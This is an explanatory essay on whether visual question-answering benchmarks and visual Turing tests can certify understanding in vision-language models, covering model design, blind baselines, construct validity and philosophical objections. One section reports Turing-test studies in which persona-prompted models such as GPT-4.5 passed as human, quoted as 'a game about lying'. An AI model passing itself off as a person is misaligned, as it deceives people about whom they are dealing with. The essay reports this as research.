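# Whether behavioural question-answering tests can certify understanding in vision-language models

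## What the tests ask and what it would mean to certify understanding

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, extract numbers from charts and scanned documents, and operate software from screenshots. Developers compare them largely by visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image, and often present a high score as evidence that the model sees, reads and reasons. Some researchers have proposed this task as a visual Turing test, in which a system's understanding of images is judged by its answers.

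Take a photograph of a wet street. A woman in a yellow raincoat is running along the pavement towards a bus, which has its doors open and the number 17 on its front. A tester might ask:

- What colour is the woman's coat?
- What number is on the front of the bus?
- Why is the woman running towards the bus?

Answering the coat question requires seeing the photograph, the number question requires reading text in it, and the "why" question requires an inference, since nothing in the photograph states the woman's purpose. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of two decades of such tests, describes a move from asking what an image contains to asking why and how, on the view that the later questions come closer to understanding. Yet the "why" question is the one a person could answer without seeing the photograph, because people who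 run towards buses mostly want to catch them. Hardly anyone could guess the bus number, although that question seems simpler.

### How a vision-language model arrives at an answer

A vision-language model is built around a language model, which works on tokens, or small pieces of text. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. To add an image, engineers have to turn it into vectors that fit the same sequence. Most current models use the design that *From Pixels to Words* (2025) describes, in which a light adapter connects a vision encoder (a neural network trained separately on images) to the language model.

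*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 processes an image. The model takes in the image at 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into 4,096 square patches. The vision encoder computes a vector for each patch. The model then pools the 4,096 vectors into 256, converts these to the format of the language model's text vectors, and places them in the prompt with the words of the question. Each of these 256 visual tokens corresponds to a square 56 pixels wide, so one token may cover both a small bus number and a good deal of the windscreen around it. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that the language model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL also receives image vectors in the same way as the vector of any other token.

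Qwen3-VL, the successor to that model, uses an adapter that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, so larger images produce more tokens (Qwen, 2025). *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares this kind of design with one that has no separate vision encoder, where a few simple layers turn each region of 32 by 32 pixels directly into a token.

A vision-language model connects the question to the picture through attention, the operation by which one token's vector takes in information from others. Gu and colleagues point out that in Gemma 3, image tokens attend to one another but cannot attend to a question that follows the image. The model therefore processes the street scene in the same way whether the question is about the coat or the bus. If it picks out the number 17, it does so later, when the text tokens attend to the image, and the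 mechanism does not require them to take in much information from it.

The language model had also learned things from text, such as why people run for buses, before it was combined with the vision encoder. Qwen first trained only the adapter, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material. It then trained the adapter, vision encoder and language model together on about a trillion tokens, mixing in plain text to preserve the language model's abilities.

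This makes it easy to see how a model can answer when no image arrives. A prompt without visual tokens is an ordinary text prompt, and the model continues it with a likely answer. It is less obvious why the model does not report that the image is missing. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this to the training objective, which rewards the model for giving a high probability to the correct answer *A*, given the question *Q* and the image *V*. The lowest average loss that any model can reach with the image is H(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when one has both question and image. For a model that ignores the image, the lowest is H(*A* | *Q*). The difference is

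H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = I(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

the information that the image adds for someone who already has the question. For the bus number this quantity is large. For the woman's reason for running it is close to zero, and on a training set full of questions like that one, a model that ignores every image does almost as well as one that uses them.

The other half of their explanation is that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so models never learn from them when to decline. Ahmed and colleagues assume that the model then behaves as if it had filled in the most likely image for the question, but they did not observe this inside a model. They have better evidence for the gap in the training data. After they added training that included blank and wrong images with the instruction to decline, the share of such images on which models answered anyway fell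 from 45–88% to 3–18%, though the models also began to decline some questions about valid images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the name "mirage" for answering as if the image were there, and found that four leading models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without the images.

### The parts of a test

An item consists of an image, a question and the answer that counts as correct. A test is a set of items together with a procedure for presenting them and scoring the answers. A bus company could write one to find out whether a model reads its route numbers. A benchmark is a test that many people use in the same form to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon, such as "multi-step mathematical reasoning". The benchmark's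 makers then use the scores to make a claim about that phenomenon.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, a set that could include tests with images. Multiple choice appeared in 40.0% of them and answers of a few words in 38.5%, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as right only if it agrees with the stored one. The format affects what a score can mean. Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan (2019) complained in *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* that when the stored answer is "eagle", exact matching penalises "bird" as heavily as "table". Multiple choice avoids that problem but allows clever guessing. The woman's reason for running has many acceptable answers ("she is late", "it is about to leave"), so an open version of the question needs a human or another language model to grade the answers, and the grader's mistakes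 affect the score.

Chance level is the score that random guessing would earn, which is 25% for questions with four options. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, or 86%. If those questions had four options each, a random guesser would get about 125 right, give or take 10, so guessing alone cannot explain 430. Guessing can still inflate the score. Suppose the model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest. Then 0.86 = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* is about 0.81.

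That correction assumes random guessing, and language models guess much better than that. According to *MMGist* (2026), a model may not need the image because the wording of the question or its options leaves only one sensible answer, or because general knowledge is enough to answer it. A fairer baseline is therefore blind accuracy, the share of image questions that a model answers correctly without the image. A score of 86% is 56 points above a blind accuracy of 30% but only 11 points above one of 75%, though chance level is 25% in both cases.

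The human baseline, the score that people reach on the same items, marks the other end of the scale. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from pictures that violate ordinary expectations. People scored 96.04% on it, and the best closed-source model scored about 60%. Without the human figure, a reader could blame the models' errors on unclear pictures or a faulty answer key. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues compared results with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. A model that matches the human score may still have reached its answers in a different way than people do.

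Test items can also leak into training data, and a model may then reproduce the answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a testing programme in July 2026 that withholds its items from model developers for this reason. The programme opened with three tests and results from one model (NIST, 2026).

### Four things that "it understands" can mean

To certify understanding is to justify, from a test result, a stated claim about what a model grasps and in which conditions. People who say that a model understands images may be making any of four claims:

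1. **Accuracy:** it answers correctly on this kind of item.
2. **Grounding:** its answers depend on the relevant content of the image.
3. **Generalisation:** it will do the same on new cases.
4. **Human understanding:** it has understanding in the sense in which people have it.

A good score nearly establishes that a model is accurate, but extending that result to similar questions still requires a small inference. NIST's *New Report* (2026), on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. A model that got 430 of these 500 questions right has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 86%. If the 500 were drawn at random from the wider population, its generalised accuracy is probably within about three points of that. Often, though, benchmark questions are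 not a random sample. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their items from whatever data was readily available, and another 27.0% took some of their items that way.

Grounding concerns what the model would have answered if the image had been different, so no score on unaltered images can establish it. The tester has to change the image, for example by recolouring the coat red, and see whether the answer changes to "red". Ahmed and colleagues measure how much the image matters by computing, for each question, the divergence between the model's answer probabilities with one image and with another, then averaging the results. The average is zero exactly when the image makes no difference to the answers. A result above zero, however, does not show that the answers are grounded in the *relevant* content. Suppose that most buses on route 17 in the training photographs were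 green, and that the model has learned to answer "17" for green buses. Its answers vary with the image but do not depend on the digits. To expose this shortcut (a pattern that yields correct answers without the ability the test is meant to measure), the tester must change the digits and leave the bus green. Kafle and colleagues made the same demand when they wrote that a good test should give confidence that a system is right for the right reasons.

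Grounding does not guarantee accuracy, since a model can use the digits and still misread them. But people who call a pass evidence of understanding normally mean that the model answered correctly *because* of what was in the picture, and showing this requires both the score and the intervention.

A model that passes both may still fail at night, on a cracked display, or when a passenger words the question differently. Generalisation covers the step from a score to differently worded items, other formats and the conditions of deployment, which the Stanford AIMS Lab counts as the more ambitious use of a score. Another ten thousand daylight photographs would shrink the margin of error but would not support this step. That requires samples from the new conditions, or a good enough account of how the model produces its answers to predict what will happen there. Even success on fresh photographs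 can mislead, because an ungrounded model can do well for as long as the old regularities hold. It will still answer that the woman wants to catch her bus when she is running because her small child has climbed aboard alone.

Human understanding is the hardest of the four to define, because people disagree about what it is. *Understanding Is a Process* (Blaha, Abrams and colleagues, 2022) collects several definitions. Herbert Simon described understanding as a relation among a system, bodies of knowledge and the tasks the system should perform, and one of his papers contains at least three full definitions and seven varieties. A model that was accurate and grounded across enough new cases would nearly meet a task-based definition like his. A more recent definition by Hough and Gluck adds that the system must act with awareness of the action's perceived purpose, which an answer key cannot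 measure. Blaha and colleagues hold that understanding comes in degrees, that a system can pass a test without the intended knowledge, and that no single test is sufficient. Anyone who claims that a model has human understanding therefore needs the evidence for the other three claims, plus a defended account of what understanding is and why behaviour, or something besides behaviour, would reveal it.

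### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can directly observe traits such as intelligence. They call these traits constructs, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. The Stanford chapter adopts a strict causal definition, under which a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it produce the differences in scores. Its example of an invalid test is a coding benchmark whose makers copied the items from a popular tutorial site. The rankings are stable and the benchmark passes every internal check, but the top models are those that had trained on the site, so the scores reflect memorisation.

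Scores don't show such causes directly, so evaluators gather indirect evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two classic kinds, which go back to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955. If two tests both measure the reading of text in images, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity). Scores on the two tests should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). If all the tests correlate equally, they may be measuring little more than a general ability to do well on benchmarks. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity.

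Validity in this sense is a property of how the scores are interpreted, not of the test alone. A high score on the same 500 bus photographs might be good evidence that a model can read route numbers in daylight but poor evidence that it understands street scenes. Official guidance is more helpful on producing scores than on interpreting them. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of evaluators, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

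How a test result is interpreted matters most when someone's safety depends on the model. One test in NIST's *AITE Overview*, the catalogue of its new programme, has 3,000 trials in which a model must recognise public safety events in images, an ability NIST describes as basic. A fire service that wanted a model to watch its cameras might cite such a result in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The service would need the model to have grounding and generalisation, because its own cameras will show streets and weather that the test images did not, but it would not need the model to have human understanding. For this test, as for any other that a vision-language model passes, the question is which of the four claims the pass justifies.

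## Question-answering tests proposed as evidence of seeing, reading and reasoning

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2014 and 2015 computer vision researchers named several tests after him, all consisting of questions about images. To pass most of them, a system had to answer correctly, but in one a judge had to mistake its answers for a person's.

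### Why image questions seemed hard to cheat on

In *Towards a Visual Turing Challenge*, Malinowski and Fritz (2014) proposed asking open questions about photographs of real scenes. Their dataset, DAQUAR, pairs photographs of indoor rooms with freely worded questions such as "Which object on the table is used for cutting?" The questions and answers contain 1,586 different nouns, whereas the best methods at the time for labelling regions of such photographs could distinguish at most 37 kinds of object.

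Malinowski and Fritz expected that a system would need perception, language and common sense together to answer such questions. They also expected it to need grounding, meaning a link between words and things in the world. The test would not score grounding, but they treated it as a hidden sub-task that any successful system must have solved, so they would take a good score as evidence of it.

A year later, Malinowski and Fritz (2015), in *Hard to Cheat*, explained why they preferred image questions to conversation. In a conversation, a machine can give generic replies that a generous judge will read meaning into. A question about what is on the table has a short answer that the tester can mark right or wrong, so the machine has to answer to the point. Writing questions and answers is also much less work for annotators than labelling everything in a scene, and the tester can compare systems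 that represent images in quite different ways.

They worried that systems would cheat by evading questions. They knew that common sense alone narrows the answer to the cutting question to a knife or scissors, but they thought a well-designed system should exploit this. It is a weakness in a test meant to provide evidence of sight, because someone who cannot see the table could still give "knife" as a good answer.

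Scoring was harder than it looked, since people often gave different names to the same thing ("night stand", "stool", "cabinet"). The first DAQUAR score, called WUPS, therefore gives partial credit. It uses a measure μ of how similar two words are, taken from a lexical database. If *A* is the set of words in the machine's answer and *T* the set in the human answer, the score for one question is the smaller of two products:

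- for every word in *A*, its best similarity to any word in *T*, multiplied together;
- for every word in *T*, its best similarity to any word in *A*, multiplied together.

The first product falls when the machine adds an item that matches nothing in the human answer, and the second falls when it leaves one out. Suppose the human answer is "knife, fork", the machine answers "knife", and μ(knife, fork) is 0.8. The first product is 1 and the second is 0.8, so the machine scores 0.8 although it missed the fork. Malinowski and Fritz later suggested collecting several human answers per question and using either the best match or the average, which made what they called social consensus the standard of truth.

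### The VQA dataset

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) applied the idea on a much larger scale in *VQA*, whose dataset has about 760,000 questions on 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes. They wanted an "AI-complete" task, meaning one that nobody could solve without solving a large part of artificial intelligence. They thought such a task should require knowledge from more than one field and have a clear numerical score.

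To get interesting questions, they told crowdworkers that they had built a smart robot that could recognise objects, scenes and facial expressions, and asked the workers to stump it. The workers were to ask only questions that required the image. Ten other people then answered each question, and a machine's answer earned

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1).

An answer that three people gave therefore counts as fully correct. This is sensible when some people write "white" and others "off-white", but generous on yes/no questions, where both answers earn full marks if three people say "yes" and seven say "no". This helps explain how a program that always said "yes" could score 70.81% on the yes/no questions, although only about 59% of people's answers to them were "yes".

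People scored 83.30% with the photograph, 57.47% with a caption in its place, and 40.81% with the question alone. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that visual information is critical to the task. The best model scored 58.16%, too far below people to count as passing. On the part of the dataset that they used for development, their best model scored 57.75% with the image and a similar model scored 50.39% without it, a difference of about 7 points, compared with 42 for people.

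"Why" questions, like the one about the woman running for her bus, were the least informative. People who saw the image scored only 21.50% on them, presumably because two people rarely give a reason in exactly the same words. A model given only the question scored 16.24%, and one also given the image scored 13.94%. Adding "why" questions therefore does very little to measure reasoning if the scoring depends on matching words.

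Agrawal and colleagues also estimated that their model performed as well as a child of 4.74 years. They asked crowdworkers how old someone would need to be to answer each question, then averaged these ages, weighting each by the model's success on that question. They tested no children, and they warned that the ages reflected only what people *think* children can do. Even so, the figure shows how easily people can turn a percentage of correct answers into a claim about a mind.

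A year later, some of the same researchers gave the fullest argument for the task in *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (Zitnick, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016). They began with the flaws of image captioning, the main alternative. A simple program can caption a photograph by finding similar photographs in the training data and borrowing the most typical of their captions. Human judges rated 21.6% of these borrowed captions as equal to or better than captions people had written for the same photograph. The more advanced methods reached 27.3%. Zitnick and colleagues took this to show that a plausible caption is poor evidence of understanding, and wanted a task that was easy to mark, hard to do and impossible to solve with shortcuts.

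They thought that specific questions would come closer to this, since a borrowed caption is unlikely to mention how many slices of pizza are on the plate. But they acknowledged that someone might solve visual question answering without "true AI", and they planned to add new questions whenever a type became too easy. By contrast, *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the early methods, called the task truly AI-complete and treated it as a proxy for progress towards deep understanding of language and images.

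### Twelve judges and 3,000 answers

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2015), in *Are You Talking to a Machine?*, came closest to Turing's own procedure. They worked mainly at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and collected more than 300,000 questions in Chinese with answers that could be whole sentences. One example question is why a bus has parked where it has. The photograph shows two men with tools at the back of the bus, so a person would guess that it has broken down. Automatic scoring was not reliable for such answers, so Gao and colleagues used human judges.

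The study collected three answers to each of 1,000 test questions: one from a person, one from the study's model, and one from a "blind" version of the model that received no image. Twelve judges split the resulting 3,000 question-answer pairs. For each pair, a judge saw the image, the question and the answer, and decided whether a person or a machine had written the answer.

| Source of the answer | Share that judges took for human |
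|---|---|
| Person | 94.8% |
| Model with the image | 64.7% |
| Model without the image | 34.0% |

Gao and colleagues reported that their model passed a visual Turing test 64.7% of the time. Two further groups of judges produced similar rates, so the result did not depend on the particular judges. But a model given no image still passed a third of the time, which puts 64.7% about halfway between that baseline and the human rate.

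The judges also tended strongly to answer "human". Machines produced two thirds of the answers, but the judges attributed only about 35% of all answers to a machine. A judge who sees a single short answer has little evidence apart from whether it is right. When Gao and colleagues had judges grade the model's answers, 62.8% were perfectly correct, close to the 64.7% that passed for human. This suggests that their test mostly measured accuracy.

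### A test with unpredictable answers

Geman, Geman and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Turing test for computer vision systems*, dealt with guessing directly. Their test asks only yes/no questions, and it chooses them so that knowing the usual contents of photographs is almost no help. It runs as follows:

1. People label the objects in a large set of street photographs, along with the attributes of the objects and the relationships between them. A program called the query engine learns from these labels which things tend to occur together.
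2. The engine proposes a question about a new photograph.
3. A human operator looks at the photograph and either supplies the correct answer or rejects the question as ambiguous.
4. The engine uses the answers so far to propose the next question, and it continues until it has a full sequence.
5. The system under test then receives the questions one at a time. After each answer it learns the correct one, and then gets the next question.

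The operator throws out questions that nobody can answer. Brown University's announcement of the test gives the example of asking whether a person is carrying something when another object hides most of the person's body.

The questions follow what Geman and colleagues call a story line. The engine first generates questions to single out one object, then questions about that object's properties and its relationships with objects already singled out. For the wet street with the bus, the first questions might be whether there is a person in the left half of the photograph, and whether there is only one. If so, the woman becomes "person 1", and the next question can be whether she is carrying anything. Once the engine has singled out the bus as "vehicle 1" in the same way, it can generate a question about whether person 1 is closer to the camera than vehicle 1. Stuart Geman hoped that such sequences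 would test something nearer to a human grasp of the scene than a list of objects. The engine could never generate a question about why the woman is running, because its vocabulary covers only objects, attributes and relationships. The questions also have a fixed form, so the system being tested does not have to understand ordinary language. Geman and colleagues regarded this as an advantage, since it made the test one of vision alone.

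The most important part is the rule for choosing questions, which requires the next answer to be nearly as likely to be "yes" as "no", given all the earlier questions and their correct answers. The engine checks this by counting how many of the labelled photographs that agree with the history so far would give a "yes". If the history has established that there is a person on the pavement, the engine will avoid asking whether the person has a head.

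The effect on a guesser is easy to calculate. Suppose that a tester asks 20 questions and sets the pass mark at 15. If the guesser has probability *p* of getting each answer right, whatever has gone before, the probability of a pass is

P(15 or more) = Σ C(20, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), summed over *k* from 15 to 20.

With *p* = ½ there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, and 21,700 of them contain at least 15 right ones. That is about 2%. The probability rises steeply as the answers become easier to guess:

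| Chance of guessing each answer | Chance of 15 or more right out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 12.6% |
| 70% | 41.6% |
| 80% | 80.4% |

On questions of the last kind, a system that never looks at the photograph passes four times out of five, so a pass would be very little evidence that it can see. The yes/no questions in VQA were close to this kind, since people who could not see the image scored 67.60% on them, though under a more forgiving scoring rule. The word "nearly" in the rule matters because, by the same calculation, blind passes become six times as common if the engine allows questions that a guesser gets right 60% of the time.

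Following the rule quickly uses up the labelled photographs. Each question with an even chance of either answer rules out about half of them, so an engine that starts with 4,000 has about 125 left after five questions and about four after ten. Four photographs are too few to estimate a probability. Donald Geman described this shortage in a student newspaper, The Brown Daily Herald (*Brothers explore future of visual Turing tests*, 2015). To keep more photographs, the engine ignores parts of the history that should make no difference, such as what is in a distant corner of the picture, but this introduces further assumptions.

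The rule also does not block shortcuts based on the photograph, because it only makes answers unpredictable from the history. A system that answers "17" whenever the photograph shows a green bus can still do well, as long as the engine has not already asked about the colour. Passing the test by Geman and colleagues would therefore be good evidence that a system uses the image, but weaker evidence that it uses the part of the image the question is about.

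No system was ready to pass the test in 2015, and Donald Geman expected that those who tried might "fail miserably". Stuart Geman wanted the test to be slightly too hard for existing systems, because researchers "teach to the test" and a harder test would change what they worked on.

### Later Turing-style studies

Another group soon applied the story-line idea to video. *A Restricted Visual Turing Test for Deep Scene and Event Understanding* (2015) used questions about events that several cameras had recorded over a long period, so a system had to connect places, times and causes. The defence company BAE Systems administered the test, so the researchers did not mark their own prototype. The researchers described the prototype's results as reasonable.

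The largest study to use human judges is *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* by Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), which collected answers from 549 people and 26 AI systems on six tasks, three mainly about language and three about vision. Another 1,126 people then judged the answers in 25,650 trials. In each trial, a judge saw one answer and said whether it came from a person or a machine. Half of the answers came from machines.

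Zhang and colleagues summarise each task by its imitation detectability, which is the average of the rate at which judges recognised human answers as human and the rate at which they recognised machine answers as machine. A value of 0.5 means the judges did no better than chance, and a value of 1 means they identified every answer correctly.

| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Detectability |
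|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning an image | 67% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Associating one word with another | 58% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Conversation, read afterwards | 66% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Naming the main colour of an image | 55% | 61% | 0.58 |
| Naming three things in an image | 53% | 63% | 0.58 |
| Eye movements over an image | 63% | 50% | 0.57 |

The values are all near 0.5, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the systems were not far from passing. But the systems were old. They included captioning models such as BLIP and GIT and, for conversation, no language model more advanced than GPT-3.5. Some of the "machine" eye movements came from programs that only predict where people look.

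Three of their other results matter more for the question of understanding. The first is that when judges could question a person and GPT-3.5 side by side, they told the two apart every time. In the conversation task above, judges only read finished transcripts. A judge who probes for weaknesses is much harder to fool than one who reads a sample, and most image tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, only give judges a sample.

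They also trained a simple statistical classifier to tell human captions from machine ones. It correctly identified 72% of the human captions and 83% of the machine ones, far better than people did. It never received the images, so it must have relied on the wording. A captioning model could therefore fail this kind of test because of its style even if it recognised everything in the picture, and a change of style could help it pass without any improvement in its image recognition.

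The third result is that a more accurate model can be worse at imitating people. GIT scored higher than BLIP on the standard measures of caption quality, but BLIP was better at passing for human. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a half-hidden dog that both people and a machine mistake for a wolf, where the machine imitates people perfectly even though it is wrong. They say they intended their tests to measure how well machines can imitate people, not how intelligent machines are.

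### Who has claimed a pass

In December 2015, *Computer system passes “visual Turing test”* (Hardesty, 2015) reported on research at MIT in which people and machines worked from images of unfamiliar written characters. Princeton University's demonstration page, *Visual Turing Test*, shows one such comparison. Visitors see ten characters from a foreign alphabet and two grids of invented ones, and decide which grid four people drew and which came from a computer program. A program passes by producing convincing new characters, without answering any questions about a scene.

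The phrase "visual Turing test" is also used differently in medicine. *Generative artificial intelligence to produce high-fidelity blastocyst-stage embryo images* uses it for a test in which embryo specialists and others tried to tell real embryo images from generated ones. Accuracy ranged from 50.1% to 55.7% across three groups, little better than chance. The low accuracy is a success for the image generator, but it is not evidence of whether any system can interpret an embryo image.

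More recent work has used the name even more loosely. In *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025), 39 volunteers tried to distinguish the places where a model looked in an image from the places where people looked. As a control, in some trials both sets came from people or one set was random, but the volunteers still had to say which was the machine's. The Turing Eye Test in *Position* (2025) involves no imitation and uses 490 images, including hidden text and distorted characters, to pose questions that are easy to check from the pixels but hard to put into words.

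The best-supported recent claim that a model passed a Turing test is about conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it over the actual person as the human 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. Participants did not ask about photographs, so the result does not carry over to images. None of these works claims that a current vision-language model passes for a person when it answers questions about a scene.

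Such a claim would probably be of little use to most buyers. If a model could read every word on a crowded shop front in two seconds, people would know at once that it was a machine. The persona instructions in Jones and Bergen's experiment suggest that its makers could prevent this by having it do less. A fire service that wants a model to watch its cameras has no reason to limit it that way.

### Benchmarks take over the role

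Developers of current models mostly judge them by whether their answers are correct. Kafle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that many of the scientists who worked on the vision-language tasks of the 2010s saw them as steps towards a visual Turing test. Developers now use benchmarks to show progress instead, and two of the best known are MMMU and its harder successor, MMMU-Pro.

MMMU (Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding), published in 2023, has about 11,500 questions from university exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. A question might show a circuit diagram, a medical scan or a few bars of sheet music, and usually has four answers to choose from. The test requires specialist knowledge and reasoning as well as sight, so it is unclear from a wrong answer which of them was missing. Final-year students in the relevant subjects, who could use their textbooks but not the internet,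 scored between 76.2% and 88.6% on questions from the test.

MMMU-Pro followed in 2024 and was designed to make guessing harder. It removed questions that language models could answer without the image and raised the number of options to as many as ten, which lowers the chance level from 25% to about 10%. It also added a version in which the question appears only inside the image, as in a screenshot, so the model has to read it before answering. Filtering out guessable questions serves a similar purpose to the rule of Geman and colleagues, but it is weaker because it removes only what particular language models could guess in 2024. A later model that knows more may be able to guess some of what remains.

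When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 84.2% on MMMU as a result in multimodal understanding. That November, Google reported 81% on MMMU-Pro for Gemini 3 Pro as evidence of multimodal reasoning. GPT-5's score is within the range of the students' scores on the original test. That is impressive accuracy on university questions with pictures, and no system from 2015 could have come close. Treating such scores as evidence of understanding or reasoning is a stronger claim. It depends on the same assumption that Malinowski and Fritz made about DAQUAR, that a system could not answer so many questions correctly without internally connecting the words to the image.

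A score within the human range on one test also does not reliably predict a similar result on another. On the illusions and visual anomalies in *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), people averaged 93.30%, while Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the comparison, scored 69.23%.

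## Arguments from philosophy and measurement theory

Philosophers have argued since 1950 about whether good answers are evidence of understanding, mostly in the case of machines that converse in text. Psychologists face the same problem whenever they use an exam to find out what a student knows.

### Judging by behaviour

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a machine could do well in his imitation game. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, one could be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. In practice, people politely assume that everyone thinks, and Turing saw no reason to hold machines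 to a stricter standard.

Turing wanted judges to probe a good answer rather than take it at face value. Examiners question students aloud to find out whether they understand something or have learnt it "parrot fashion", and Turing imagined doing this with a machine that had written a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. A tester could question a model in the same way about a photograph of a woman running along a wet street. If the model answers that she is running to catch the bus, the tester can ask what in the photograph suggests this, and whether she would still need to run if the driver were standing on the pavement.

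The usual objection is that people do not judge one another by behaviour alone. Each of us knows what goes on in our own mind when we give a sensible answer, and other people have similar brains and learnt to speak in similar ways, so their answers probably have similar causes. A vision-language model has a very different structure and learnt from far more text than anyone could read. The same answer is therefore weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person, although this does not show that the model lacks understanding.

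### Being taken for a human

Turing predicted that by about 2000, the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the full results of the experiment in which GPT-4.5 did better than people. The 284 participants, some students and some paid online workers, played 1,023 five-minute games.

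| System | Taken for the human | Interrogator right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

Turing's figure is a low bar. GPT-4.5 exceeds it without a persona, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, falls only seven points short. Jones and Bergen used a stricter standard, under which a system passes if interrogators are no better than chance at telling it from a person. GPT-4.5 and Llama met it reliably only with the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

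The persona, which told GPT-4.5 to use slang, doubled its success rate without changing anything the model had learnt, so the success rate does not measure understanding. Jones and Bergen explain it better, as a measure of how well a system matches the interrogator's idea of a person. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says, "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models." Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they decided that a witness was human because it did not know something, they were usually right.

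The passes do not depend on the short time limit. In a further study with 15-minute games, participants took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The passes may not depend on English either. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to catch ChatGPT 5.2, because Finnish makes up little of the training data and spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. The model wrote its own persona instructions. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the result is compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong. The judges' reasons are more informative. In 23 exchanges they cited colloquial language as a sign of a human author, and they were right in only two.

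Segersven and Henttonen argue that critics who call this surface mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. That seems fair, since ELIZA did so much worse than the models with personas. But that competence is conversational, and nobody in these experiments asked about an image. They also cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but unconvincing about fear and training discipline. Gao and colleagues ran the one image test of this kind with a blind control, a model that answered without the image. Judges thought a third of its answers came from a human, so being taken for a human is poor evidence of grounding.

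### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block raised an objection that applies even to a judge who never makes such mistakes. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers who write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's contributions are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would never give a foolish answer, but Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

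Block knew that nobody could build this machine. He needed only to show that it was conceivable, because he was attacking the view that intelligence *is* the capacity to respond sensibly. Testers need to know only whether sensible responses are good *evidence* of something more than that capacity. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber addressed this question in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007).

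In an interactive proof, a verifier who cannot inspect a system puts randomly chosen questions to it, so that a cheat is less likely to survive each further round. Suppose that a system would answer a share ε of the possible questions badly. The probability that it answers *n* independently drawn questions well is

(1 − ε)^*n*.

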